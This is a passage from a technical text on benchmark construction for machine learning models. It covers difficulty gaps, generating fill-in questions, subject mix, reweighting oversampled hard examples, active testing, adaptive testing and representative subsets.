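Ten of the 25 benchmarks had a mismatch of at least 0.10, and eight had a gap of at least 0.10. The mismatches are fairly reliable, with a typical standard deviation of 0.011, although a benchmark with a mismatch close to 0.10 could be above or below that threshold.

A large mismatch isn't necessarily a fault. It doesn't show whether a benchmark has too many easy questions or too many hard ones, and an uneven benchmark may be closer than an even one to what a particular user needs. Small benchmarks also have large gaps by chance. If thirty questions were scattered at random along the scale, the largest gap would average roughly 0.13, so AIME26's gap is not unusual. HumanEval's is more of a concern, since the largest gap among 164 random questions would average only about 0.03.

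An evaluator can bring a benchmark closer to a chosen target by removing questions from the crowded parts of the scale. Sun and colleagues did this for eight mathematics benchmarks, using the uniform target. They compared each benchmark's ranking of the 12 models with the ranking from the other seven benchmarks. The average rank correlation rose from 0.890 to 0.930, while removing the same number of questions at random gave 0.895. However, more than half of the improvement came from one benchmark, Minerva-Math, and three of the eight didn't improve.

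#### BenchFill

Sun and colleagues also developed BenchFill, which writes new questions to fill the gaps.

1. Choose the largest gap and aim for the difficulty at its midpoint.
2. Ask a language model to rewrite four existing questions of similar difficulty, producing four new versions of each.
3. Discard versions whose official answers another language model judges to be wrong.
4. Run the original 12 models on the rest and estimate each version's difficulty, keeping the models' abilities fixed.
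5. Use the versions closest to the midpoint as starting points for the next round, for up to eight rounds.
6. Have at least three human experts check the best version before adding it.

Adding three new questions to each of eight benchmarks reduced the sum of the three largest gaps by 33% on average. Three perfectly placed questions would have reduced it by 35%, and a simpler rewriting method with the same budget reduced it by 18%. Sun and colleagues have since released longer versions of four mathematics benchmarks, including a version of AIME24 with 50 questions instead of 30.

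These results show that BenchFill can produce questions of a chosen difficulty, but not that the longer benchmarks detect more progress. The true difficulties are probably a little further from the target than estimated, because the method picks the best of up to 128 versions using noisy measurements. A new question that closely resembles the one it came from also adds less information than an independent question would.

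### The mix of subjects

Two tests can have the same mix of difficulty and still cover different subjects. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2026) presents BenchHub, a collection of 54 existing benchmarks in which each question has labels for subject, skill and cultural context. To find out how much the subject mix matters, the researchers scored 15 open models on 1,000-question tests assembled in four ways: at random, balanced by subject, with the subject mix of the MixEval benchmark, and with that of Chatbot Arena. They made 100 tests of each kind.

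Changing the mix of questions moved a model's accuracy by an average of 3.4 points in English and 5.0 in Korean, and by 7.3 points in the most extreme case. A model's typical rank differed significantly in just over half of the comparisons between two mixes. But with 100 tests of each kind, even a small shift can be statistically significant, and the overall order of the models stayed largely the same. Models do have different strengths, though, and 29.5% of model pairs changed order between science questions and questions about art and sports.

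The researchers also built a test for choosing a legal chatbot, using questions that require legal knowledge, reasoning and free-form answers. The top two models on a test balanced by subject swapped places on this one. Only results from real legal work could show whether the new winner is the better legal assistant. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* shows that anyone who picks a general benchmark also picks a mix of subjects, whether or not they mean to.

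### Oversampling hard examples and reweighting

Take the model from the first section that gets 99% of easy inputs and 60% of hard ones right, and suppose that 10% of the inputs in use are hard. On a test with equal numbers of each, it scores 79.5%. To estimate its accuracy in use, the evaluator weights each group by its share in use:

0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 60% = 95.1%.

Equivalently, the evaluator can use importance weighting, which weights each example by its group's share of inputs in use divided by the group's share of the test. Here an easy example counts 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 times and a hard one 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 times. The evaluator can report accuracy on easy inputs (99%), on hard inputs (60%) and in use (95.1%).

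Reweighting works only if the hard examples in the test are typical of the hard examples in use. More precisely, according to Mehrbakhsh and colleagues, the test examples at each level of difficulty must come from the same distribution as the target examples at that level. The test may then contain any number of examples from each level.

They checked this with image classifiers. Their tests were half ordinary images and half hard ones from the same source. They measured an image's difficulty by the average error of earlier models on it. They divided the images into five levels of difficulty, measured accuracy at each level, and reweighted the results to match the original mix of levels. The table compares this estimate with the accuracy they measured directly on the original mix.

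| Classifier and dataset | Hard images added | Raw score | Reweighted score | Measured on the original mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | The hardest available | 69.1% | 76.4% | 76.7% |
| Simple network, CIFAR-10 | The hardest available | 26.6% | 33.6% | 33.8% |
| Simple network, Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | The hardest available | 57.3% | 74.3% | 75.1% |
| Simple network, Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | The hardest, with equal numbers from each class | 65.4% | 78.8% | 75.0% |

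In the first three rows, the reweighted score is within a point of the true accuracy, even where the raw score is 18 points too low. In the last row, the reweighted score is nearly four points off, because taking equal numbers from each class gave the test a different mix of hard images from the original data.

A failure screen can still meet the condition if designers keep a random sample of the examples that the filter model got right, as well as those it got wrong, and record the size of each group in the pool. They can then reweight any model's results to the pool's mix. If the filter model is a poor guide to difficulty, the estimate is less precise but still correct on average. Nobody can do this for ImageNet-A, because its designers discarded the photographs that the networks recognised and then chose the clearest of the rest by hand.

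Reweighting also limits the damage from wrong labels among the hard examples, since it restores those examples to their original share of the score. The wrong labels remain, however, so the accuracy on hard examples alone will still be wrong.

### How many hard examples to include

Including extra hard examples can make even the representative score more precise. Let W₁ and W₂ now stand for the shares of easy and hard inputs in use, a₁ and a₂ for the model's accuracy on them, and n₁ and n₂ for the numbers in the test. The variance of the reweighted score is

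W₁² · a₁(1 − a₁) / n₁ + W₂² · a₂(1 − a₂) / n₂.

For a fixed total, this is smallest when each n is proportional to W · √[a(1 − a)]. The square root measures how much the results vary within a group. With the same figures as before, that gives

easy: 0.9 × √(0.99 × 0.01) = 0.090

hard: 0.1 × √(0.6 × 0.4) = 0.049.

Hard examples should therefore make up 0.049 / (0.090 + 0.049), or about 35% of the test, even if the evaluator cares only about accuracy in use. Results on easy examples are so predictable that adding more of them makes the estimate only slightly more precise. The table shows the standard errors for a test of 1,000 examples.

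| Hard examples | Standard error of the reweighted score | Standard error of accuracy on hard examples |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (the share in use) | 0.57 points | 4.9 points |
| 354 (the best share) | 0.44 points | 2.6 points |
| 500 | 0.46 points | 2.2 points |
| 900 | 0.91 points | 1.6 points |

A test with the same mix of easy and hard examples as in actual use would need about 1,700 examples to match the precision of a 1,000-example test with the best mix. The exact share of hard examples matters little. A test split evenly between easy and hard examples is almost as precise overall as the best mix, and it measures accuracy on hard examples better. Only a test made almost entirely of hard examples loses much precision on the representative score.

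The same approach reduces the number of examples needed to compare models. For models A and B from an earlier section, detecting B's 2-point lead took 1,323 examples when 10% were hard, assuming the models' mistakes were independent. When 35% are hard and the total is reweighted, it takes about 740.

The best share of hard examples depends on accuracies that the evaluator doesn't yet know, so it helps to estimate them first with a small trial. For a model that gets 99.9% of easy examples and 90% of hard ones right, the best share would be about 51%. If a model is equally accurate on both groups, oversampling either one doesn't help to estimate its overall accuracy.

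### Active testing

Active testing is a way to choose which inputs to label when an evaluator has plenty of them but can label only a few. According to *Active Testing* (2021), picking the inputs on which the model is least certain would make the model look worse than it is, because those inputs tend to be harder than average. The evaluator therefore has to choose inputs at random with known probabilities, then correct the results for those probabilities.

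Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, use the following correction. For N inputs in the pool and M labels, let qₘ be the probability of picking the input chosen at step m. That input's loss gets the weight

vₘ = 1 + [(N − M) / (N − m)] · [1 / ((N − m + 1) · qₘ) − 1],

and the estimate is the average of the weighted losses. If all the remaining inputs are equally likely, every weight is 1. If M is much smaller than N, an input that was ten times as likely as under random choice gets a weight of about 0.1.

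A second model, the surrogate, predicts the labels, and each input is chosen with a probability proportional to the loss expected from those predictions. In practice, this favors inputs on which the two models disagree. The surrogate can be small. Llama 2 7B, given a few labelled examples in its prompt, worked well as a surrogate for Llama 2 70B. Across four text-classification datasets and budgets of up to 400 labels, the median error of the estimate was 32% lower than with random choice.

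Their experiments estimate the average loss, which depends on the model's confidence. For plain accuracy, choosing examples in proportion to expected errors can select too many hard ones. In the example with 99% and 60% accuracy, 82% of the sample would be hard, and the estimate would be no more precise than one from a random sample.

Wrong labels can also spoil the estimate. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, active testing with the larger surrogate did badly when evaluating the larger model. Berrada and colleagues found that 67% of the 136 sentences on which the model's loss was above 3 were mislabelled. Removing all 136 solved the problem. The likely cause is that two confident models agree on the right answer to a mislabelled sentence, so it has little chance of being chosen. When it is chosen, its loss and weight are both large. One sentence with a loss of 5 and a weight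 of 50 would add 2.5 to the average of 100 labels.

Checking the labels of high-loss examples would be safer than removing them all, because a third of those sentences had correct labels and the model got them wrong. The correction also makes the sample representative only of the pool, so if the pool doesn't resemble the inputs in use, the estimate won't reflect the model's accuracy on those inputs.

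### Adaptive testing

An adaptive test gives each test taker questions near their level, as some school exams do. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to language models.

1. Use the results of 102 earlier models to estimate each question's difficulty and discrimination with item response theory.
2. Estimate the new model's ability from its answers so far.
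3. Ask the unused question that provides the most information about a model of that ability, and update the estimate.
4. Stop when the budget runs out, and report the ability instead of the accuracy.

They tested the adaptive method on six models at many points during training. With 100 questions, its scores fluctuated a fifth as much from one point to the next as those from an earlier method with the same number of questions. Its scores on one benchmark also predicted a model's rank on another benchmark of the same skill slightly better. With ten questions, the advantage was larger, and the predicted rank was off by 10 places on average instead of 20.

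The questions an adaptive test asks aren't representative, and different models get different ones, so their raw accuracies mean little. To estimate a model's accuracy on a particular mix of questions, an evaluator can use its estimated ability to calculate its chance of answering each question correctly, then average those chances over the mix. But this assumes that the model is less likely to succeed as difficulty rises, and OpenAI's codex-mini did worse on the easiest tier of medical questions than on the next one. An adaptive test would soon stop giving it easy questions and could miss that weakness, so adaptive tests are a poor choice for finding unexpected failures on simple inputs.

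They also depend on the earlier models. If a new model is far better than those 102, the estimated difficulties may not apply to it, and there may be no questions at its level.

### Subsets that imitate the full benchmark

An evaluator who trusts a large benchmark but can't afford to run all of it can look for a subset that gives the same results. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this for *ChartAct*, which has 1,440 questions about interactive charts, each in two versions, one with the chart alone on the page and one with it inside a dashboard. For the most expensive models, they chose 300 questions of each version. They used the full results of eight cheaper models to look for a subset that matched the full set on each model's accuracy, the gaps between models, the number of models that solved each question, and the types of chart. They added questions one at a time, then tried up to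 25,000 random swaps and kept those that improved the match.

The eight models' scores on the two subsets differed from their full scores by only 0.06 and 0.13 points on average, and their order stayed the same. A random sample of 300 questions would typically be off by about two points. However, the search was designed to match these same eight models. The best of them averaged 66% on the full benchmark, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 84.5% on the subsets. It probably solved many questions that most of the eight failed, and their results are little help in predicting which ones. Its score may therefore be no more precise than one from a random sample.

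A subset can also rank models well but estimate their scores badly. In *EffiEval*, Wang, Ying and colleagues (2025) choose questions that together activate as many of one model's neurons as possible, without using any scores. They compared four ways of choosing 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, on 17 models.

| Method | Kendall correlation with the full ranking | Average error in the score |
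|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.874 | 2.9 points |
| Clustering (representatives of groups of similar questions) | 0.870 | 2.8 points |
| tinyBenchmarks (based on item response theory) | 0.796 | 2.1 points |
| EffiEval | 0.959 | 4.1 points |

The best method for ranking models was the worst for estimating their scores, and vice versa. EffiEval argues that only the ranking needs to match the full test's, since scores change whenever the mix of questions does. That's reasonable for choosing between models, but a hospital deciding whether a model is accurate enough to use needs the error rate.

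A careful selection may be no more representative than a random one, so the two are also worth comparing. Gusev and Zaytsev (2026), in *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, tried to choose a few whole datasets that would reproduce the ranking from a large collection. For time series classification, five of 112 datasets gave a rank correlation of 0.95 with the full ranking. For recommender systems, the same selection methods were hardly better than random choice, and the difference was usually not statistically significant.

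### When the mix in use is unknown or changing

Reweighting, active testing and matched subsets can all precisely reproduce a chosen mix of easy and hard examples, but that mix may not match the inputs in actual use. For the model with 99% accuracy on easy inputs and 60% on hard ones, accuracy in use is 97.1% if 5% of inputs are hard and 91.2% if 20% are. This six-point difference is far larger than the standard error of a good 1,000-example test, which is less than half a point, and adding more test examples wouldn't reduce the difference.

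It is therefore most useful to publish the accuracy and number of examples at each level of difficulty, so that readers can apply their own weights. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues recommend plotting these figures as a curve, which can also show changes that are not visible in the total. In their experiments, classifiers trained on extra hard images usually did better on hard images but often did worse on easier ones. For a single number, they suggest the area under the curve, which gives each level of difficulty the same weight. This is close to the uniform target of Sun and colleagues and has the same limitation, which is that equal weights may be very different from the mix of difficulty in use.

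The curve also depends on which models define difficulty and how many levels there are. Too few levels put easy and hard examples in the same group, while too many leave each group without enough examples for a reliable estimate. If the important difference between inputs is their subject or whether they contain a shortcut, grouping them by difficulty won't reveal it.

Sometimes a rough estimate of the share of hard inputs is enough to choose between models. In an earlier example, one model was the better choice if fewer than one in six inputs were hard, and the other was better if more were. A company that isn't sure whether 5% or 10% of its inputs are hard can still choose the first model.

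An evaluator can also estimate the mix of easy and hard inputs from a sample of real inputs. The sample doesn't need labels if the measure of difficulty doesn't require correct answers, as with a model's confidence. If 10% of a sample of 1,000 inputs are hard, the margin of error on that share is about 2 points, which changes the estimated accuracy by only about 0.7 points. When the mix shifts, the evaluator can measure it again and reweight the old results without rerunning the test.

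Weighting the test examples fails if the inputs change, for instance if users start asking about a new product. The new hard inputs are then unlike the hard examples in the test, and no choice of weights will correct for that. The only way to find out whether this has happened is to label some recent inputs chosen at random. With 200 of them, the margin of error is about 3 points for a model that is 95% accurate. That is too imprecise for comparing two good models, but it would easily reveal a fall to 80%.
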